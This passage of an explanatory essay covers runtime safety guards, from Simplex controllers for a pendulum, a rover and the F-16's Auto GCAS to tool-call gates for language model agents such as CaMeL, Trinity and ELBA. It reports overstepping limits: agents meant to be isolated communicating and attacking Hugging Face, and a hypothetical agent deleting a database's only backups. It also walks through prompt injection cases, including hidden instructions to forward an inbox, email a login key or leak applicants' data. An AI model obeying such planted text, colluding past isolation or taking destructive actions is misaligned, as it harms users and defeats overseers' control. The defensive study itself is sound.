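| 0.9 | 0.9 (outward) | 2.025 | Switch, but too late: the object reaches 1.15 |

The outward-moving object at 0.8 would have stopped at about 0.87 under the fallback controller, well within the limit. The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states, so the guard intervenes earlier than it has to, which reduces performance somewhat. An ellipse that included unrecoverable states would be much worse, because the guard would let the machine enter them.

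The guard also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as the index fell below 1, a faulty learned controller could immediately push the index up again, and the two controllers might alternate many times a second. Designers avoid this by setting a lower threshold for handing control back. With a threshold of 0.1, an object at position 0.2 moving outward at 0.1 has an index of 0.063, so the learned controller could resume.

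The guard has to predict the state that a command would produce and test that state before letting the command through, because testing only the present state can miss a problem. For example, an object at position 0.7 with speed 0.5 has an index of 0.93 and passes. If the learned controller then accelerates it outward at 1 for a tenth of a second, it reaches position 0.755 and speed 0.6, where the index is 1.17 and the test fails.

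### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a guard of this kind for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller must move the arm to keep the rod balanced upright. The state consists of two angles and their rates of change, so P is a 4×4 matrix.

The learned controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The fallback controller multiplied the error in each of the four numbers by a fixed amount and added the results. Balancing a pendulum doesn't require a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a guard when a simple controller can do the whole job, because the guard adds parts that can fail and software that someone can attack. But an upright rod falls quickly, which makes it a good test of timing.

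Both controllers ran on the same chip, in separate virtual machines. Linux and the neural network ran in one, while the other held the guard, the fallback controller and a small operating system with predictable timing. Linux had no direct access to the sensors or the motor, so the network's commands could reach the motor only through the guard's virtual machine. Every two milliseconds, the guard checked the index and checked whether a new command had arrived from Linux. When the index reached 1, the fallback controller took over until the index fell below 0.1.

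In one test the team gave the pendulum a strong push. The network drove it further toward falling, the guard switched controllers, and the fallback steadied the rod before the network resumed. The team also measured each operation 10,000 times:

| Operation | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the index | 0.174 µs | 0.382 µs |
| Decide which controller to use | 0.113 µs | 3.124 µs |
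| Send the state to Linux, run the network and return its command | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

In the worst case, the neural path took about 10,000 times as long as computing the index and finished only 24 microseconds before the four-millisecond deadline. A larger network would have needed faster hardware but would not have changed the guard's calculation.

The guard checked only the pendulum's current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set between two checks. They left the prediction out because the chip had little time and memory to spare, their ellipse was conservative, and the problem never arose in their experiments. Those are reasonable grounds for a laboratory demonstration, but they leave the guard well tested rather than proven. The team also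 checked the ellipse in simulation, starting from many points on its boundary and varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%. The fallback recovered the pendulum every time, though they note that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

Their other machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself about 20 meters along a corridor. Writing equations for every possible obstacle would have been impractical, so the guard used distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures range with laser light. The guard limited the rover to 1.5 meters per second in an outer zone around an obstacle and to 1 meter per second closer in. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person let it continue.

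The team sent the rover straight toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 meters per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard sent a stop command within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The guard slowed the rover on the bends, and the rover finished the course without hitting anything.

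The sides had weaker protection. The team made the zones there smaller because the corridor was only about two meters wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. They reasoned that the network's last layer could never output a speed above 1 meter per second, which was slow enough to avoid a collision. The guard therefore relied on a property of the component it was supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that property. The rover still got through, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones were adequate.

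### A guard against the pilot

The unverified controller can also be a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 pilots, who sometimes become disoriented or lose consciousness in tight turns. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft hits the ground.

An aircraft has too many variables, and terrain varies too much, for a single ellipse to work, so Auto GCAS keeps computing the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It always uses this same maneuver, which pilots know from training and engineers could verify beforehand.

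In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organization dates its figures, so the present total may be higher. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

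A count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents is an estimate rather than a record of service. The flight tests give better evidence of reliability. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, reports that by the end of testing in 2010 the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure.

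The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and began a recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

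### Switching or correcting

The pendulum's guard and Auto GCAS replace the original command entirely. A guard can instead change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Suppose that a vehicle is 8 meters from a wall and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 meter per second squared. At distance d and speed v, it can still stop if the margin

h = 2d − v²

is at least 0. At 8 meters this allows any speed up to 4 meters per second. One rule for correcting commands is that the margin may never shrink, per second, by more than its present size. The margin can then approach zero but not cross it. With acceleration a, it changes at the rate −2v(1 + a), so while the vehicle moves toward the wall the rule becomes

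a ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1

If the learned controller keeps asking for full acceleration, the two kinds of guard respond like this at 8 meters:

| Speed (m/s) | Acceleration with a switching guard (m/s²) | Acceleration with a correcting guard (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |

The switching guard leaves the learned controller alone for longer than the correcting guard does, but then brakes as hard as it can, which passengers would dislike and which can wear out machinery. The correcting guard's gentler action suits the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can upload code to drive a group of small robots. The staff can't verify every visitor's program, so a correcting guard adjusts the commands just enough to prevent collisions, and the experiment stays close to what its author intended.

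The drawback is that the guard has to find the smallest safe change in every control cycle. This is quick for some machines, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that for others the search may not finish in time or may find no solution. They also say that small fluctuations near the boundary can make corrections switch rapidly on and off, whereas Hobbs and colleagues present smoothness as the method's main advantage. Both may be right, because Hobbs and colleagues seem to be describing the equations, and Jäger and colleagues how the method behaves with noisy sensors.

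### A fallback that nobody has verified

Sha's design requires a verified fallback controller, which can be hard to build. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, remove this requirement with a variant called black-box Simplex. It starts with a stored sequence of commands that is known to be safe, such as steering a car to the side of the road and stopping. Each cycle then goes as follows:

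1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a whole sequence that begins with this command and ends in a state where staying safe is easy.
3. The guard checks the entire sequence against a model of the machine.
4. If the sequence is safe, the guard stores the rest of it as the new backup plan and carries out the learned controller's command.
5. If not, the guard ignores both controllers and follows the plan that it stored in the previous cycle.

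The machine always has a checked plan, so neither controller has to be correct. A bad fallback controller makes the machine less useful, because the guard will keep rejecting its sequences, but it can't make the machine unsafe.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in simulations of 12 robots crossing a circle and 15 F-16s on courses that met in the middle. The fallback for the aircraft used collision-avoidance neural networks that nobody had proved safe. All the robots reached their targets without colliding, and the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

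This approach requires a more complicated guard. Computing x^T P x for the pendulum takes a few multiplications, whereas checking a sequence for 15 aircraft means predicting all their movements, allowing for disturbances, before the next command is due. A guard this complicated may not meet Anderson's third requirement, that it be small enough to analyze completely. Mehmood and colleagues accept this because they think it is easier to make a checker fast than to prove a controller safe.

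### What a guard depends on

A guard first needs to measure the state of the machine. Nesti and colleagues' rover had both a camera and a LiDAR, but they gave its guard only the LiDAR data because a LiDAR measures distance directly. Distances estimated from images are less accurate, and processing images often requires another neural network. Auto GCAS checks its incoming information and will not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

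This is harder for machines that have to understand their surroundings. A rule about pedestrians is useful only if something identifies the pedestrians, and at present that is usually a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex guard for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. Under this proposal, the network that identifies objects would report "unknown" when its evidence is poor, so that the guard can respond cautiously. This would not help when the network is confident but wrong.

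The recoverable set has to be right for the real machine, and engineers calculate it from a model. Jäger and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of its path. They deliberately reversed the steering commands and let the guard respond. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, predicting one control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters. The real robot did much worse:

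| How far ahead the guard predicted | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The equations left out details like wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting further ahead compensated for this by making the guard intervene sooner, but the team found a suitable prediction horizon by experiment rather than proof. They then set the horizon to 0.6 seconds and let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban test track. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 meters of the path and needed about one short intervention per run.

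Experiments with random faults probably overstate how well a guard protects against a hostile controller. In theory the guard works equally well against both, because its test doesn't depend on who chose the command or why. But a hostile controller could look for states where the guard's model is wrong, and random faults are less likely to lead to those states.

The fallback controller must be able to put the machine in a safe state. A rover can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can move into an orbit that keeps it clear of others. Even a good fallback can be wrong in some situations. Auto GCAS does not pull up during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, or during aerial refueling, when another aircraft is a few meters away. The designers had to anticipate these exceptions, and the system does not protect the aircraft during them.

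All this has to happen before the machine leaves the recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues' guard took 0.028 milliseconds on average to reach a decision, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle. It was this fast because they had computed the recoverable sets beforehand, which took more than an hour and a half on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller. Their robot's state had only two variables, and the computation grows quickly with more, so guards for complicated machines tend to simulate a recovery while running, as Auto GCAS does.

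Finally, the learned controller must be unable to change the guard or get around it. The pendulum's guard came close to meeting Anderson's requirements because it ran on a small operating system and had sole control of the motor. The rover's guard also had its own virtual machine, but it ran on Ubuntu Linux with a large package of robotics software, which the team said sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Nobody could analyze all of that software completely. The simulated attack didn't test the isolation, because the team sent it through a channel they had built for the purpose.

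Isolation also has to cover the time before the guard starts. Verified boot can provide that isolation, and a small guard is short enough for a reviewer to read before signing it. The guard's off switch also needs protection. F-16 pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, which made them more willing to trust it, but a learned controller must not be able to turn off its guard.

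## Can the same kind of layer guard a language model agent?

A language model agent works in a loop. The model reads some text and writes a request to use a tool, such as one that sends an email, runs a command or edits a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model acts on the outside world only through these tool calls, so a guard placed between the model and its tools is in the same position as the pendulum's guard, which had sole control of the motor.

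The pendulum's guard also needed speed, a measurable state, a known set of recoverable states and a safe fallback. With an agent, speed is hardly a problem and the guard can be given sole control, but the other conditions mostly don't hold.

### A gate on every tool call

A gate on tool calls can be a short, ordinary program. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes one called PunkGo, which treats the model as untrusted. Each agent has a list of what it may change and how, and PunkGo refuses everything else. It can also hold a risky action until a person approves it. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds.

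A large model usually takes far longer than that to choose an action, so the delay is negligible. A gate can even wait an hour for somebody to answer, a delay that would have let the pendulum fall.

The gate must also be the only route to the tools. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents in which three narrow interfaces lead to the model, the tools and the stored data. They acknowledge that their security argument fails if an agent keeps a password or direct connection that lets it bypass those interfaces. Whoever installs the system is responsible for making sure the agent has neither.

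A gate also has to work at a level where requests have a clear meaning. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would be nearly useless because the same click can open a page or delete an account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points to ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that the clicks produce. Shell commands are also hard to check. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) mentions a fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. When an agent chained several commands together, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands.

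Isolation between agents has already failed on a large scale. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that they can contain the agents they test, and reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. An unknown channel between agents is a serious problem for a gate even if every tool call passes through it, because a gate that examines one agent's calls at a time may allow each call and miss what the agents are doing together.

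### Why harm is hard to measure

The pendulum's guard could compute its danger index from four numbers. Nobody has a similar index for a language model agent. The agent's state includes every file, account and inbox it can reach, and the harm it does may depend on what people conclude from its messages.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space on a database system. In the backup volume it finds a folder named "active", misunderstands the name and deletes the contents, which were the only restore points in use. The agent had permission to delete files, and the command was valid. The same command would have been routine maintenance in another folder.

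The specification also changes with the task, whereas a drone's forbidden zone stays the same from one instruction to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has read text from strangers, which could influence any model that works out the new permissions.

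Stopping is often a good fallback for an agent, but not always. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some customers may be in both and others in neither. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, note that a stopped agent may have unfinished tool calls or may have given its access rights to another program. They want the system to cancel those calls, revoke the rights and record what it could not undo. Databases can group several changes so that either all of them happen or none do, which would keep the customer records consistent, but other actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

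### One email through CaMeL

Some rules for agents don't require a measure of harm, such as the rule that text from strangers must not control what the agent does. Attacks that break this rule are called prompt injection. EchoLeak, the malicious email that made Copilot leak data, was one. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system that enforces the rule with ordinary code.

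CaMeL extends a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. The planning model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but is never given emails, web pages or other outside text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and can't call any tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it like this:

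1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a fixed message to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the email. It stores the text under the name "email" and records that it came from outside.
3. The interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the result as "address" and marks it as derived from "email".
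4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the last email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the instruction, so the program stays the same. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the interpreter accepts only an address from it, so at most it can return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the stranger, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL catches the substitution in step 4, unless the user approves the address without checking it.

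The interpreter's labels record two things about every value: which sources influenced it and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses them mathematically as pairs of sets. If the program computes c from a and b, then

sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, then only Bob may read a summary of both. A rule can block the summary from being sent to anyone else, and the interpreter can enforce that rule without analyzing the text.

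These labels don't show whether a value is correct. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) criticizes CaMeL and similar systems for this, because a rule based on origin has to refuse correct values from an untrusted source along with false ones. In Willison's example, Bob's real address gets the same label as the stranger's. If neither address is on the user's list, the user sees the same kind of question for each.

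Outside text can still influence which parts of a program run. If the planning model writes "if the email says the meeting is off, delete it from the calendar", anyone who can send the user an email can cause the deletion. CaMeL guarantees only that the email can't add steps to the program.

Because the program exists before any tool runs, software can check it as a whole. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take and searches the map for one that breaks a rule. The rules can include things that must happen. For example, a security team might require an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. An agent that opened a ticket and then stopped would break this rule without making a forbidden call, so a gate that checks one call at a time would miss it. When the search finds a bad path, the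 planning model receives a description of it and tries to repair the program. *CaMeLoT* handles loops cautiously, and its map may include paths that could never occur, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

### How many tasks does it cost?

Researchers usually test such defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work while some of the data it reads contains attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version of CaMeL on the full set of 97 tasks and 629 attacks, next to its own system:

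| | CaMeL | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack, of 97 | 29 | 59 |
| Tasks completed during an attack, of 629 | 195 | 356 |

None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Another defense, Progent, also completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL completed half as many as either rival, but both rivals let some attacks through. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to the test, so the gap may be smaller when CaMeL's own developers set it up.

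Zhou and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the messaging program Slack. Their own system, ELBA, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced rules on data. It completed only about 15% more when neither did, so most of the difference came from the rules and how each system applied them. ELBA has the agent write programs in Haskell, whose compiler can reject forbidden actions before they run. Unlike CaMeL, it lets a model read some data before deciding what to do next.

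Neither system let any of the 105 Slack attacks succeed, even with the rules switched off. Current models recognize these old attacks, so a perfect score on them no longer shows much about a gate. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the test harsher for ELBA. Whenever a model read an attack, they forced it to carry out the attacker's instructions. Each model went through 735 runs:

| Model | Attacks stopped without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
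|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 494 | 294 |

With the rules on, ELBA stopped all 735 attacks for every model. This is much better evidence for a fixed gate than the ordinary benchmark, because the result didn't depend on the model resisting the attacks. But the rules reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%.

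Such a layer could reduce task completion more in real use than on a benchmark. In a test with GPT-4o, *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defenses on AgentDojo and on a newer benchmark with more tasks that change as the agent works. With the best defense, a specially trained model, task completion fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53% on the newer benchmark. CaMeL seems particularly ill-suited to tasks that change because it has to write its program before reading anything, but someone looking for a cheap flight, for example, decides what to do next after seeing the prices.

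*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a whole desktop. The planning model has to anticipate what might appear on the screen, so its programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. A language model's answer decides 24 of those 40 branches, and each gives an attacker a chance to steer the agent down a path the program already contains.

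Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this kind of tradeoff. Their designs limit an agent's actions so that it can't solve arbitrary tasks. That is reasonable for an assistant that only books meeting rooms, but people buy general-purpose agents because they can do things nobody planned for.

### When one agent instructs another

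CaMeL's protection can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup with three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarized it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data, but the messaging agent received the summary as part of its orders. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

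The repair is to send data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The repair reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the most capable models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave their agents no rules about individual tool calls. A rule based on labels might not have helped, because the planning model wrote the outsider's address into the program, which made the address look trustworthy. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email wherever the address came from.

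### A gate that expects the model to be compromised

CaMeL prevents outsiders from changing the agent's plan, but it relies on the planning model to turn the user's request into a sensible program. If that model misunderstands the request, or has a backdoor or a hidden goal, only the rules on individual tool calls limit what its program can do. The pendulum's guard, by contrast, made no assumptions about the neural network.

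Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a design called Trinity that is closer to the pendulum's guard. Its planning model does read documents, emails and web pages, and Bhattarai and Vu assume that an attacker may take it over completely. The model can only propose actions from a fixed list, each with parameters of a fixed type. A gate then computes

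σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

where the context includes who the user is and how sensitive the data is. The function σ is ordinary code with no language model in it, so persuasive text has no effect on it.

Suppose a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's login key to an attacker, and the planning model proposes that email. The gate blocks the email and records the reason, which is that the key is labeled "confidential" and the rule for emails forbids confidential content unless somebody has formally released it.

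| | CaMeL | Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| What the planning model reads | Only trusted instructions | Untrusted documents as well |
| When it decides on the steps | Before the agent reads any data | As the agent works |
| What a malicious document can change | Values, and which existing branch runs | Any proposal |
| What stops a forbidden action | The fixed program and rules on each call | Rules on each call |

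Trinity should be more flexible because the planning model can react to what it finds. But if a harmful action is on the list and no rule forbids it, an attacker who controls the planning model can make the system carry it out. CaMeL would still block that action if it wasn't in the original program.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can't replace such a gate. A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, and an attacker can imitate any mark of where the text came from. They conclude that some text can always make the model treat a stranger's words as an order. They only sketch the proof and don't show how hard such text would be to find, so their argument rules out a guarantee from training but doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed.

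Trinity has not yet been shown to work in practice. Its proposed targets include allowing no forbidden actions, blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, and reducing completed tasks by less than 10%. The last target looks ambitious compared with ELBA's losses of 33% to 44%.

### Two rules for a bank's assistant

Consider an assistant that pays a small company's bills. The owner wants it never to pay an account that isn't on an approved list, and never to pay out more than $5,000 in a day. The gate stores the list and a running total. Suppose the assistant requests these payments in order:

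| Request | On the list? | Day's total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 to a supplier | Yes | $2,000 | Allow |
| $2,400 to the landlord | Yes | $4,400 | Allow |
| $500 to the supplier's "new account" | No | $4,900 | Refuse |
| $900 to the supplier's usual account | Yes | $5,300 | Refuse |

The gate compared two account numbers, so it didn't have to detect that the invoice requesting the "new account" was forged. A programmer could write this gate in a few dozen lines of code, and it would work equally well whether the model was confused, hijacked or malicious.

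Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter rule for payments, in which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. That would block all four payments if the assistant had taken the details from emailed invoices. The list is more useful here, though a false invoice in the name of a listed supplier could still get paid. The money would then go to a known account, and the loss would be at most $5,000 a day. The assistant must not be able to edit the list, or it could approve the new account itself. If the supplier really has changed banks, a person has to update the list.

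Suppose the bank's own assistant answers customers' questions, and the bank wants it never to give misleading advice. A customer with $10,000 asks what a savings account pays, and the assistant replies "5% interest", an answer it takes from the bank's own fact sheet. The answer is misleading because the account pays 5% a year for only the first three months, and then 1%. Over the first year the customer would earn about $125 + $75 = $200, or 2%.

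The bank could fix this answer by adding a rule that any message containing "5%" must also contain "for the first three months". But another customer might say she needs her money back in June, and the assistant might recommend an account without mentioning its penalty for early withdrawal. Every word of that answer could also be true. Whether it misleads her depends on what she has said, what she already knows and what she is likely to assume. The bank can keep adding rules for known mistakes, but it can't list in advance every true statement that might give somebody a false impression.

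Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit. They claim that Trinity prevents actions a user has no permission to take, not that it prevents all harm. Someone with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones.

### May the enforcing layer contain a learned part?

Checking for misleading advice probably requires a language model, but Bhattarai and Vu say that such a model doesn't belong in the trusted computing base. They want every part that enforces a rule to be free of language models, because a learned filter reads the same text that misled the agent and may be misled in the same way. Willison also objects to defending AI with more AI. An attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that a 99% effective filter misses. If each new attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A real attacker can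 do better by learning from each failure.

Christodorescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call the trusted computing base of today's agents probabilistic, because it includes a language model that may answer the same question differently each time. They compare this to a processor that usually, but not always, blocks data from running as code. They suspect that provable defenses on such a base may be impossible.

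The opposing argument starts from cases like the deleted backups, where no fixed rule about permissions would have stopped the command because the agent was allowed to delete files. Stopping it required working out what the folder was for. He and Yu propose a panel of language models, from different developers and with different roles, that examine each proposed change and vote on it. A fixed gate checks the signed votes and makes the change only if enough of the panel approves. In tests based on 500 invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds.

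That is a large improvement, but He and Yu left the ambiguous scenarios, where judgment matters most, out of these figures. They also acknowledge that an attacker could hide instructions to the panel inside the proposed change, since the panel has to read it.

AgentKernel uses both kinds of check. A language model screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent. Fixed rules then examine each action, and if they can't settle a case, a second language model checks whether the action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues say that the logic of all their security layers is inside the trusted computing base. That would include both models, but neither appears in their later list of its components. Sharma and Shah explicitly put classifiers outside the trusted computing base. In their design, the classifier produces an assessment and fixed code enforces the result.

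Redrawing the boundary of the trusted computing base doesn't by itself make a system safer. Which parts belong inside it depends on what "security" means in a given case. A classifier can fail completely without letting through a payment to an unlisted account, as long as a final check against the list can block any payment. But preventing misleading advice depends entirely on the classifier, even if fixed code carries out its decision.

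What matters more is whether a learned part can grant permission or only withhold it. Let R be true if the fixed rules allow an action, and C be true if the classifier approves it. A gate could use either of these rules:

allowed = R AND C

allowed = R OR C

An attacker who fools the classifier can do anything if either the classifier or the fixed rules can approve an action alone (OR), but only what the rules permit if both must approve it (AND). AgentKernel mostly follows the AND pattern. An agent gets only the permissions that its developer, its operator and the current context all allow, and the operating system separately limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach. These limits still apply if the second language model wrongly approves an action.

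When checks are combined with AND, the classifier can still block harmless actions. The desktop programs in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* average 41 tool calls. If a classifier had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each harmless call, independently of the others, it would interrupt about a third of tasks that long. Some of those interruptions would come partway through a task that is unsafe to leave unfinished.

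A gate can pass doubtful cases to a person, but people are unreliable too. Operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly, as He and Yu note. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Zhou and colleagues suggest using fixed rules to reduce the number of approval requests. If the rules show that an action is safe, nobody has to approve it, so the reviewer has more attention for the actions that need judgment.

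## Can a small checker certify what a large model produces?

A gate on tool calls has to judge each action with whatever information it has. Its designers could make it allow an action only if the model supplied evidence of the action's safety that a short program could check. Finding that evidence might take a large model days of computing, but checking it could still be easy, just as the component in Sha's sorting example could confirm that a list was in order without being able to sort.

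### Code that carries its own proof

George Necula worked out this idea for ordinary software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). An operating system's kernel sometimes runs a stranger's program inside itself for speed. One example is a packet filter, a short program that picks out the network messages an application wants. A faulty filter could read or overwrite the kernel's own memory, and a signature would show only who had approved it. In Necula's scheme, the author sends a proof along with the program:

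1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "a filter may read only the packet it is examining".
2. The author writes a filter and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The kernel scans the filter and derives a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the filter obeys the policy.
4. A small checker goes through the proof and confirms that it proves this statement.
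5. The kernel runs the filter at full speed, with no further checks.

The author can't attach a valid proof of something irrelevant, because the kernel derives the statement from the filter it actually received.

Suppose that a packet has n bytes, at positions 0 to n − 1, and the kernel promises that n is at least 64. A filter reads the byte at position 14 and calls its value i. If i is n or more, the filter rejects the packet. Otherwise it reads the byte at position i and accepts the packet if that byte is 6. Both positions have to lie inside the packet, and the proof takes five lines:

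| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n ≥ 64 | The kernel's promise |
| 2 | 14 < 64 | Arithmetic |
| 3 | 14 < n | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | i ≥ 0 | i is the value of a byte |
| 5 | i < n | The filter tests this before the second read |

Line 3 covers the first read, and lines 4 and 5 cover the second. The checker takes the lines one at a time and confirms that each reason is allowed and supports the claim, without having to find a proof itself.

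Suppose somebody deletes the test to save time. In a 64-byte packet where i is 200, the filter would read memory beyond the packet. But the kernel would derive a new statement, and the proof could no longer use i < n as an assumption. Line 5 would then have no support, so the checker would reject the filter. If somebody instead changed the 6 to a 7, the proof would still pass. The filter would pick out the wrong packets, though it still couldn't read memory outside the packet. A signature would catch that change, so it can make sense to use both a proof and a signature.

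A proof doesn't depend on a secret key that someone could leak. In 1997, a compiler could produce proofs automatically for simple properties such as memory safety, but people had to do much of the work by hand for most other properties.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

Mathematicians have built similar checkers for their own proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so people write and check such proofs with a program called a proof assistant. Lean is a popular one.

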